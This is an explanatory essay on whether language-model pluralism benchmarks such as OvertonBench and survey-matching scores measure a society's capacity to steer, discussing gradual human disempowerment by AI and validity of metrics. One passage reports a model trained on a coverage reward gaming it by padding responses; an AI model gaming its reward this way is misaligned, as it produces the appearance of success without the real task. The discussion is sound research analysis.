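# Do pluralism metrics for language models measure a society's capacity to steer?

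## Background: pluralism scores and a society's capacity to steer

A pluralism metric measures how well a language model's outputs represent differing human views. Some metrics count the viewpoints a model expresses on a contested question, some compare its answers with an opinion survey, and others test how faithfully it adopts a perspective a user requests. A society's steering capacity is the extent to which its members can jointly set a direction, have outcomes follow it, notice failure and change course.

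Pluralism metrics and concern about steering capacity come from separate literatures. The metrics grew out of a technical complaint about how developers train models on human preferences. The concern comes from people who study what happens to governments, markets and cultures as AI takes over human work. A high pluralism score is evidence that people remain in charge only if the score would be lower without their control. Readers can easily overlook this condition because both groups write about "alignment" with what humans want.

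### How preference training pools human judgments

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then adjust its behaviour, and one prominent method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They then tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

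The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to relate rewards to annotators' marks. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the probability that an annotator prefers y to an alternative z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The model predicts an even split when the rewards are equal, and predicts that about 88 percent of annotators will pick y when its reward is higher by 2. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded marks most probable.

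Fitting one reward function r for everybody, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. This assumption does little harm where annotators mostly agree. Where they disagree about values, there may be no shared truth to recover, and the fitting procedure becomes a voting rule, though hardly anyone involved thinks of it as one. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward that can vary freely from response to response, the fitted rewards rank responses exactly by their Borda scores, where a response's score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

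An example adapted from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), shows the effect. The question is whether a city should expand car-free streets. In the paper's hypothetical figures, 50 percent of people want to expand broadly, 30 percent want to expand with exemptions and 20 percent want to keep current access. Suppose also that people at both ends take exemptions as their second choice, and that the middle group splits evenly over which end is worse. Broad expansion then ties with exemptions, 50 to 50, and beats current access 65 to 35. Exemptions beat current access 80 to 20. Each option's average share over its two contests is 65 percent for exemptions, 57.5 percent for broad expansion and 27.5 percent for current access. So exemptions get the highest reward, although only 30 percent of people put them first and 50 percent put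 broad expansion first.

Many people would call the compromise the right answer, and as Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule favours broad acceptability over intense but divided support. The classic complaint is that it also favours blandness. Tuning then compounds the effect, because under strong optimisation even a small gap in reward can move a large share of the model's probability onto one response, hiding the 50–30–20 split. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), averaging is likely to dilute the strong preferences of large subgroups and smooth away the rare but important preferences of minorities.

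Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, tunes the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it has the same problem, because it replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and still contains no theory of whose preferences count.

### The pluralist response

According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), discontent with using a single reward motivated pluralistic alignment. In the field's founding statement, *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues argued that human variation is useful information, which training on an averaged preference discards. Their early evidence was that almost all the models they tested gave answers closer to those of human survey populations before alignment training than after it. Those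 models date from the Llama 2 generation, so the finding explains why the field began but is a poor guide to current systems.

Sorensen and colleagues defined three ways a model might handle disagreement, which the car-free streets question illustrates. An Overton-pluralistic model covers the range of reasonable views, so it would present broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and current access. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a perspective on request, so if a user asks it to put people with limited mobility first, its answer follows from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does, which here means 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time.

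Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies its human reference, the people whose judgments define success. The city's residents, the country's adults and residents over 65 are three different references, and a model can match one while misrepresenting another. Once the reference is fixed, a pluralism metric compares model outputs with some account of human views, but it does not measure what the council then does with the streets.

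Sorensen and colleagues mostly defended pluralism on grounds of customisation, the technical value of modelling disagreement, and respect for diversity as a value in itself, rather than collective control. But they also presented one type of benchmark as a concrete approach to democratic AI alignment. It models the members of a chosen "jury" separately and combines their ratings by an explicit rule. This makes it easy to treat pluralism scores as evidence about who holds power.

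### Losing influence without a takeover

Unlike many accounts of catastrophic AI risk, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which no system turns on the people who built it. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, and they ask what keeps them that way.

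Part of the answer is that people exercise explicit control by voting, striking, boycotting, donating and choosing what to buy. The larger part, on their account, is implicit and comes from institutions' need for people to run them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and labour has received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, so producers have to make things people want and pay people to make them. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can stall or refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living people to hold it, which limits the damage it can do. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

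AI can weaken both supports at once. A firm replaces staff with cheaper and faster systems because its competitors are doing so. As wages shrink, households lose spending power and, with it, their influence over production. As more tax revenue comes from AI profits, the state has less reason to invest in its citizens or to fear their displeasure. Automated policing removes the officer who might have refused an order. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on what to legislate, draft the laws, and interpret existing ones. The closest historical parallel that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so depends little on its citizens. The parallel supports the claim about incentives, but oil states still employ human police and clerks, so it is only weak evidence of what full replacement would do.

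In Kulveit and colleagues' account, human preferences can come to matter less even when every AI system does what it is asked. The purchasing agent buys well, the tax software collects the right tax, and the drafting assistant writes the bill it was asked for. Human preferences lose influence through the combined effect of individuals and institutions following local incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems would not solve the problem by checking one another. If the state redistributed AI profits to people who had lost their wages, for instance, they think this would move the burden without removing it. Citizens who once funded the government would live on its payments, so the government would gain leverage over them just when it needed them least. They also doubt that people would see the problem in time, since growth could be rapid and public services excellent throughout.

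This whole argument is based on incentives and includes no measurement of how far the process has gone. Its last step, from lost influence to humanity's permanent disempowerment or even extinction, is the most speculative. A reader can reject that step and still accept that collective influence might erode even if every AI product works as its users intend.

### What steering capacity includes

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what people would be losing. It defines people as in control when they can choose realistic goals and reliably reach them, provided that the goals would not have come about anyway. This last condition rules out cases like the sunrise, which humanity wants and gets but does not control.

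At the largest scale, Chin and colleagues describe control as a shared capacity "to set and reset goals" that decide what kind of future humanity will live in. Their example of success is the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover after the bans took effect. They concede that humanity has no seat of authority and no deliberately designed procedure for such decisions, so talk of humanity "setting a goal" is always somewhat loose. Some social theorists argue that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that this disagreement is largely about emphasis, and that we need some notion of control to distinguish a society that can redirect its institutions from one that has lost the ability. That seems right, and the distinction holds even if control is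 only ever partial.

The four parts of steering capacity follow the same pattern, and the city shows how each can fail separately:

- **Setting a direction.** Residents can reach a joint decision about the streets. This fails if they cannot form one, or if the only options on the table come from a planning system that nobody can question.
- **Having outcomes follow.** The streets change because of the decision. This fails if residents vote for closures and the traffic software goes on sending cars through.
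- **Noticing failure.** Residents can find out that, say, ambulances now take longer. This fails if the only figures come from the operator whose performance is in doubt.
- **Changing course.** Residents can amend or reverse the policy. This fails if everyone knows about the ambulances and the city has no practical way out of the arrangement.

Steering capacity comes in degrees, and it always belongs to a particular group and concerns a particular matter. It is easy to confuse with other good things.

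A society's welfare is distinct from its capacity to steer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for when people keep substantial wealth, crime falls and services improve, but people gradually lose the power to direct any of it. A society in full control of its affairs can also choose badly and suffer for it.

A group can have little say in how its society is steered even when its views are widely and accurately represented. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Their cultures are in some respects more vibrant and more widely available than ever, with elaborate new art and stronger ties between tribes, but the peoples themselves remain marginal within the states that govern them.

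Individual choice can also grow while joint control shrinks. A resident may have ten navigation apps to choose from but no influence over which streets carry the traffic. Chin and colleagues therefore treat individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as separate scales of control. They describe humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for the person who makes them.

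### What a score must do to detect a loss

Steering capacity is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers have to infer it from indicators, which can be poor. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about its target. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the score, so the same metric could be excellent evidence that a model covers residents' views and worthless as evidence that residents can change their streets. Benchmark developers do not routinely check construct validity. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4 percent came with any evidence of it.

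A score can detect a loss only if the loss changes the score. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden base their account of validity on this idea in *The concept of validity*. They hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They contrast this causal condition with a tradition that relies more on correlation.

A score can look impressive and still fail the condition. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained language models to represent sentences with the same internal arrangement found in brain scans of people exposed to those sentences, and the similarity score rose from 0.10 to 0.34. When he trained models on targets that no longer matched sentences to their scans, the score still reached 0.31. Most of the score therefore didn't depend on the match it was supposed to indicate, and Rahbar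 calls such a score insensitive.

A detector's reading must also stay the same when only something other than its target changes. *Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this requirement into a routine check for psychological tests. Two measures of one trait should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske remarked that the second condition seems too obvious to state and that published tests often fail it.

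AI benchmarks can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A higher score may therefore mean that a model has become better at reasoning. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the tone of values-survey questions shifts models' answers by a non-negligible amount, so a model's position on a map of world cultures is misleading without an error region. A valid score must be stable under such changes, but stability does not establish validity, because a score that never changed for any reason would also be stable.

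One ratio combines both requirements. It is the probability that the score falls if steering capacity has been lost, divided by the probability that it falls if capacity is intact. The ratio is higher when the score falls more often with a loss or less often without one. Suppose a score falls in 80 percent of cases with a loss and 70 percent of cases without one. Someone who thought a loss was 10 percent likely should raise that estimate to only about 11 percent after seeing the score fall.

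Estimating the numerator of that fraction requires cases in which people's collective influence differs. A leaderboard provides none, because it varies the model and holds the society constant. Even a large, careful comparison of models therefore doesn't show what the same score would be in a city whose residents had lost control of their streets.

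## Coverage and diversity of viewpoints

The Overton window is the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues named Overton pluralism after it. By their loose standard, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the window W(x) for a question x as the set of all reasonable answers. A model's response M(x) is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or combines all of them, written M(x) = W(x). Few responses will do this, so researchers measure how close a response comes.

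### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani recommend two ratios. Let H be the set of views that people in the human reference support, and M the set of views in the response. Coverage is |M ∩ H| / |H|, the share of supported views that the response contains. Validity is |M ∩ H| / |M|, the share of the response's views that people support.

Suppose a city's residents hold five views on car-free streets, and a model offers three of them plus one that no resident holds. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and validity is 3/4, or 0.75. If the model adds three more views that no resident holds, coverage stays at 0.6 while validity drops to 3/7, about 0.43. If it instead offers only one popular view, validity rises to 1 and coverage falls to 0.2. A model can therefore raise either ratio while lowering the other, and the formal definition requires both to equal 1.

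Both ratios need a rule for deciding when two passages express the same view. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used a classifier to test whether one sentence implied another. The test set had 3,132 situations, such as taking down the web forum 4chan, each with a list of relevant values, such as free speech. A value counted as covered if at least one sentence of the response implied the listed explanation of why that value mattered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that this method assumes a fixed list of values and does not measure whether people who hold a view feel represented. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) instead breaks natural discussions into separate claims and uses those claims as the reference for coverage.

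Coverage also depends on how finely researchers divide up opinion. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 wrote book reviews in the voices of different personas, and together the reviews covered 98 percent of the topics human reviewers had raised. Coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower for every model tested. A model can mention the plot, the prose and the ending without combining them into the judgment a particular kind of reader would make.

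### OvertonBench

The most thorough attempt to measure coverage with real people is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues built from a study of 1,208 people in the United States. The sample matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. For each of three questions from a set of 60 contested ones, participants wrote a short answer, then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 on how fully each represented their perspective. They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

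An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online tool for mapping opinion, identifies viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike. It chooses the number of groups separately for each question. A viewpoint counts as represented if its group gives the answer a mean rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's coverage on a question is the fraction of viewpoints represented, and its OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

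The groups seem to reflect real differences, since participants approved of 85 percent of the statements they saw from their own group, against 49 percent of those from other groups. But many groups are tiny. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found an average of 9.6 groups on political questions and 7.1 on the rest. It found 13 on the question about gay conversion therapy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to that question represented two of the groups, which together held 82 percent of the respondents, and scored 0.15. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.38 by representing three more groups, which added about 5 percent of the respondents, or roughly one person per group.

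A weighted version of the score counts each group by its size, which can change the result greatly. On the gun-control question, o4-mini's answer represented two of the six viewpoints, held by about 61 percent and about 5 percent of participants, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models scored zero on that question.

Across the 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 after an adjustment for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and Google's Gemma 3-27B lowest, though only Gemma differed significantly from the average. A model that represented exactly one group per question would score 0.17. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight answers represents it, the score is 0.69, so a user who consulted all eight models would still miss nearly a third of the viewpoints.

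The models look worse when the results are weighted. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below that. The models therefore missed common views as well as rare ones.

Developers had released all eight models by April 2025, so these scores describe systems several generations old. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated version to avoid recruiting a new panel for every release. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts how a participant would rate an answer, based on that person's written response and their ratings of other answers. The researchers tested it on the 15 political questions by replacing the human ratings of one model's answers with predictions and recalculating the scores, for each of the eight models in turn. The rank correlation with the human scores averaged 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical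 order.

That figure makes the automated judge look better than it is, because every run kept the human ratings for the other seven models. Ranking all eight predicted scores against all eight human scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26. The correlation is low largely because of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini placed first and people placed seventh. The human scores are close together, so small errors can change the order. Even so, a developer who used the judge to choose between similar models could easily choose wrongly.

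Subject to that caution, the same judge scored later models on the political questions, giving Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. The older o4-mini still had the highest score, 0.36. These few scores show no sign that coverage improves as models become more capable.

Coverage is also different from neutrality. Seven of the eight models appear in an earlier study, Model Slant, in which people compared pairs of answers for political bias. On the 15 questions the studies share, the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, so models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) treats this as proof that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output. Seven models are too few to prove that, since unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of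 the time. But the conceptual point doesn't depend on the correlation, because a bland centrist answer can strike both parties as fair and still leave out most of the window.

### Training a model for coverage

Developers can train for coverage directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) had small models write several responses to each prompt, scored each response with a program, and adjusted the models to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The score consists mainly of coverage, the fraction of reference views that the program can pair one-to-one with views in the response, and uniqueness, the fraction of the response's views that remain after the program merges near-duplicates. Coverage has five times the weight of uniqueness.

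The trained version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.2 on new prompts from the same dataset, compared with 21.0 without the training. The test measured whether a model's sentences implied the reference views. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when the prompt explicitly asked for many perspectives.

The advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. On an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.43. The untrained model scored 0.34 when asked explicitly for multiple perspectives, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.44. These results can't be compared with the human scores of 0.35 to 0.41 because the judge and benchmark were different. Training clearly raised coverage, but some of the gain on the original dataset may come from learning how its reference views are phrased. Those views are also an indirect record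 of what people would say unprompted, since a language model wrote them and people only reviewed them.

Fu and colleagues also found that a model can learn to exploit a coverage score. When they removed the uniqueness term, responses kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, but coverage was no better than before. Restoring the term stabilised the length, but giving it the same weight as coverage lowered the coverage result from 54.6 to 43.7 on prompts with five reference views.

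Their reward has no term like validity. If the model adds a distinct view that nobody holds, coverage stays the same and uniqueness cannot fall, so the reward does not penalize the addition. Training on this reward therefore encourages a model to list more positions, whether or not anyone supports them.

### Variety without coverage

Many studies of "diversity" measure only how much a model's outputs differ from one another. A standard measure is entropy, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y. Entropy is zero when the answer never changes, one bit when the model splits evenly between two answers, and two bits when it splits evenly among four. The formula doesn't compare the model's answers with people's. Wu and Bodhwani point out that entropy can be high because of uncertainty that doesn't reflect human disagreement, and that low entropy is appropriate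 where people strongly agree.

Other measures compare the meanings of outputs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Semantic spread is the average distance between pairs of outputs. *More Is Not More* (2026) first reduces each response to its separate opinions, so that remarks like "I agree with your point" do not distort the result. It then distinguishes alpha diversity, how widely one set of opinions is scattered, from beta diversity, whether two sets occupy the same region. A model's opinions could be as scattered as the residents' but occupy a different region.

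In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured both spread and overlap with people. They collected human and model responses to three open-ended tasks, including thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A human response counts as covered if at least one model output lies within a set distance of it. A second measure, similar to validity, is the share of model outputs that lie near some human response.

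Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increased coverage but reduced the share of outputs near a human response. In the unusual-uses task, average coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while that share fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A fresh human sample of the same size covered 0.89 of the reference responses, far more than any model. Only 0.90 of that sample lay near the reference responses, a smaller share than for the models, because people give unusual answers more often. The models reached typical responses more easily than unusual ones, and each additional model in a pool added less coverage. Yang and colleagues tested only open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may differ for larger systems.

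Coverage and variety can also differ within a single answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient leave. The researchers adapted the OvertonScore to check whether an explanation mentioned the values favouring each option, such as preventing harm on one side and respecting the patient's wishes on the other. Average coverage was 0.86.

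Each model answered every case ten times, and the recommendations hardly varied. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy of the choices was zero. Among physicians, it was 0.86 bits, which is the entropy of a case where 18 of the 25 choose one option and 7 choose the other. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. Mentioning both sides can still help a patient who reads the whole explanation, but we can infer very little about the final advice from a high coverage score. A clinic using one model would give nearly the same recommendation every time it saw the same case.

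Evidence on how similar models are to one another is mixed. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites work on 27 models whose outputs contained a much narrower set of claims than basic web searches. Chandak and colleagues used the choices of models and physicians to infer how much weight each gave to four medical values, and found no significant difference between how much these weights varied among models and among physicians. The findings are compatible, since models can draw on the same claims and still weigh them differently. Neither result shows how many of the relevant human views the models cover.

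### Which topics come up at all

A coverage test starts from a question and a set of known views. Peter and colleagues studied which topics models raise when the question leaves the options open. They wrote 64 versions of a request for a sentence on the best or most promising approach to the climate crisis, and sampled 50 answers to each version from each of 29 models, for a total of 92,800 answers. They used GPT-5-mini to extract the key terms, then assigned the terms to 48 topics through manual sorting and automatic classification. A manual check found the assignment 89 percent accurate.

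The main comparison covers eight families of open models. For each family, it includes a base model, trained only to predict text, and two post-trained versions, one of similar size and one larger. Base models had the greatest semantic spread. Post-training reduced it, and the larger post-trained models had even less.

Post-training changed how often models mentioned some topics. In the large post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high as in base models. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as almost 45 times more likely to appear, which overstates the effect because it treats odds as probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10 percent of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 83 percent. Socio-political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less common after post-training.

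Four commercial or more recent models, mostly low-cost ones such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, largely followed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing more often. Asking them to brainstorm widely before answering brought back some of the missing topics. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, stayed closest to the base models overall.

A second experiment on poverty and homelessness gave similar results. Across 51,200 answers from 16 models, average semantic spread fell from 0.71 in base models to 0.59 in large post-trained ones. The odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold, while the odds of mentioning landlord reform fell to about a twentieth.

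The baseline in these experiments is another model, not human responses, so the experiments show what post-training changes but not which topics people would raise themselves. Because the prompt allows only one sentence on the best approach, the model also has to choose. A model that names renewable energy every time might still describe social and economic change well if a user asked for a range of views.

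The study is a useful supplement to OvertonBench because a model could score well on coverage when a user asks about a known controversy and still leave whole families of options out of its ordinary answers. Peter and colleagues worry that these omissions would narrow public agendas, since people pay more attention to what they hear about often. The worry is reasonable, but they measured models' answers, not the effect on readers.

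### Paraphrases, invented views and idle questions

Suppose a model answers the car-free streets question with four differently worded arguments for broad expansion. It has covered one of the residents' five views, so its coverage is 0.2. A measure of vocabulary would still show plenty of variety, and a program that counted matching passages might count four views as covered. Fu and colleagues ran into this problem when their first matching method linked several sentences to the same reference view. Training with one-to-one matching raised the coverage result on prompts with five reference views from 39.4 to 54.6.

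OvertonBench is less vulnerable to repetition in the answer, because residents whose view is missing will rate the answer low no matter how often it repeats another view. But if the clustering algorithm splits supporters of exemptions into two groups over a minor difference, the unweighted score counts their position twice.

OvertonBench does not measure validity, so an answer that represented every group could also include positions that nobody holds and still score perfectly. Adding a validity ratio would penalise these invented views, but it would also penalise originality. A proposal to close the streets only on school mornings might be exactly what the residents need, but if none of them has thought of it, it would count against the model just as a fabricated opinion would. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments, describes deciding which views are valid as a recognised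 difficulty in the field. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that datasets record who proposed each view, who validated it, and where those people disagreed. This would not settle which views belong in the set, but it would let readers see whose judgment the score depends on.

The last difficulty is the choice of questions. A model could list every view that residents hold about the colour of the bollards, and score 1 on both coverage and validity, while the council decided the ambulance routes without residents' input. OvertonBench partly addresses this by excluding political questions that participants in a pilot study rated as very unimportant, but the remaining 60 questions all count equally. The question of whether soulmates are real affects the overall score as much as the one on climate policy. Only 15 of the questions are political, and DeepSeek V3, which ranked first overall, scored lowest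 of all eight models on those.

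## Matching a population's opinions

OvertonBench's main score gives a viewpoint the same weight whether half the participants hold it or only one does. Distributional pluralism takes the proportions into account. For a question x and a group of people g, the model's probability of giving each answer y should be close to the share of the group that gives it:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

To match the city's residents on car-free streets, a model's target shares are 50 percent for broad expansion, 30 percent for exemptions and 20 percent for current access. Sorensen and colleagues saw two limits to matching a population's opinions. The model repeats harmful opinions as often as people in the population hold them, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

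### Measuring the distance

Suppose the model's percentages are 70, 20 and 10. Total variation distance adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

½ (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.3 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.1|) = 0.2

A fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents'. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)), measures how much more surprising the residents' answers are, on average, to someone who expects the model's percentages than to someone who knows the true ones. Here P is the residents' distribution and Q is the model's. The divergence is 0.13 bits in this example, and swapping P and Q gives 0.12. The order matters most when the model gives no probability to an answer that some residents chose, because the divergence from P to Q is then infinite.

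Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between them (here 60, 25 and 15 percent) and averages the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. The result is the same in both directions and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1. In this example it is 0.03. Some papers instead report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.18 here, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

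Unlike these measures, Wasserstein distance accounts for exemptions being a middle position, because it counts how far answers must move along an ordered scale. To match the residents, 10 percent of the model's answers must move one step, from broad expansion to exemptions, and another 10 percent must move two steps, to current access. The distance is the average move across all answers, 0.3 steps. Several benchmarks divide this distance by the longest possible move, here two steps, and subtract the result from 1, which would give the model an "alignment score" of 0.85.

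### What an overall distance can hide

Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical population of two equal groups, such as residents with and without cars. In the first group 80 percent prefer option A, and in the second 20 percent do. A model reverses the two groups, giving A 20 percent in the first and 80 percent in the second. Across the whole population, A gets 50 percent from both the people and the model, so the total variation distance between them is 0, a perfect score. Within each group it is ½ (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. A planner who asked this model what residents without cars wanted would get the opposite of their majority view.

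A model can also score a small distance while omitting a minority's view. In Wu and Bodhwani's other example, 70, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model gives no weight to a view that one person in ten holds. A model that predicted 60, 30 and 10 would have the same distance but give weight to all three answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence distinguishes the two models, at 0.06 for the first and 0.01 for the second, but both values look small. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking rare answers separately.

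Recent models make errors of this type on real questions. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted how survey respondents had answered questions about vaccines. In the survey, 43 percent of respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. Gemini 3 Flash placed 28 percent of them in that category, Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed 14 percent and GPT-5.4-mini placed 5 percent. GPT-5.4-mini put 86 percent in the middle category and never predicted one of the survey's answers. Part of this loss of variation comes from the task, since a conventional statistical predictor using the same six variables also produced less variation than the real answers, but GPT-5.4-mini's predictions varied much less than that predictor's.

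### One model, three scores

Surveys record people's answers, but researchers have to choose how to obtain a model's distribution of answers. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters A, B, C and D, have it answer many times and count the results, or ask it to state what percentage of people would choose each answer.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tried all three methods with the same questions and models. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.55 when measured by token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 sample answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. A guess that gave every answer an equal share was 0.36 away, so GPT-4 did worse than an uninformed guess by the first method and better by the other two.

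A biased-coin test by Meister and colleagues helps explain the gap. They told the model the coin's chance of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the chance it had been given. When it wrote 30 flips or stated the percentages, the results were much closer. Token probabilities show which answer the model is about to give, and a model trained to give good answers tends to concentrate on one. Stated percentages show what it predicts about other people, so the two can differ.

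Counting sampled answers also adds noise. Even 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution were 0.115 away from it on average, by chance. With five samples, a common number in cheaper studies, each answer's share can only be a multiple of 20%.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, found a similar pattern across three surveys. For their five main models, alignment scores averaged 64 out of 100 when the models answered each question five times and 80 when they stated percentages. Repeated answers did better in some cases, including on some questions about US public opinion.

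Researchers now usually ask a model to state what percentage of a population holds each opinion, because models look most accurate when tested this way. This works for estimating public opinion, but someone who asks a chatbot about car-free streets gets an answer rather than percentages. A model can describe residents' disagreement almost perfectly and still give them all the same advice.

### Survey benchmarks and current results

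Two datasets appear throughout this literature. OpinionQA uses Pew Research Center surveys of people in the United States, which allow comparisons by party, race and other characteristics. GlobalOpinionQA combines Pew's international surveys with the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries.

SimBench, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), is broader. It brings together 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, and includes moral dilemmas and economic choices as well as opinions. Its score compares the model's total variation distance with that of an equal-shares guess:

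S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / guess's distance)

A perfect model scores 100, and a model no better than the guess scores 0. Of 45 models, all from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten scored below zero. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 0.142 away from the human answers to 59 Pew questions on economics, while the guess was 0.271 away. Under the SimBench formula, that would be a score of about 48, though on a much narrower set of questions.

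Alignment scores based on Wasserstein distance look far more impressive, partly because even an uninformed guess scores high. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with people in 66 countries on 144 World Values Survey questions, and GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86 out of 1. On Grief-Albert and colleagues' questions, guessing that equal shares of people chose each answer would score about 0.81, and Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 0.91, so a good model would score only about 0.10 higher than an uninformed guess.

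Averages over countries also hide large differences. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Liu and colleagues compared these results with a simple baseline that gave every country the average opinion of all 66. This average matched most countries, including Libya, Egypt and Myanmar, better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did.

Describing the group in the prompt doesn't reliably improve the match. Kambhatla and colleagues found that adding demographic details often left the match unchanged or made it worse. In SimBench, the leading models scored lower on specific groups than on the general population. The largest drop was 9.9 points, for groups defined by religious practice. SimBench's group test uses questions on which groups differ most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

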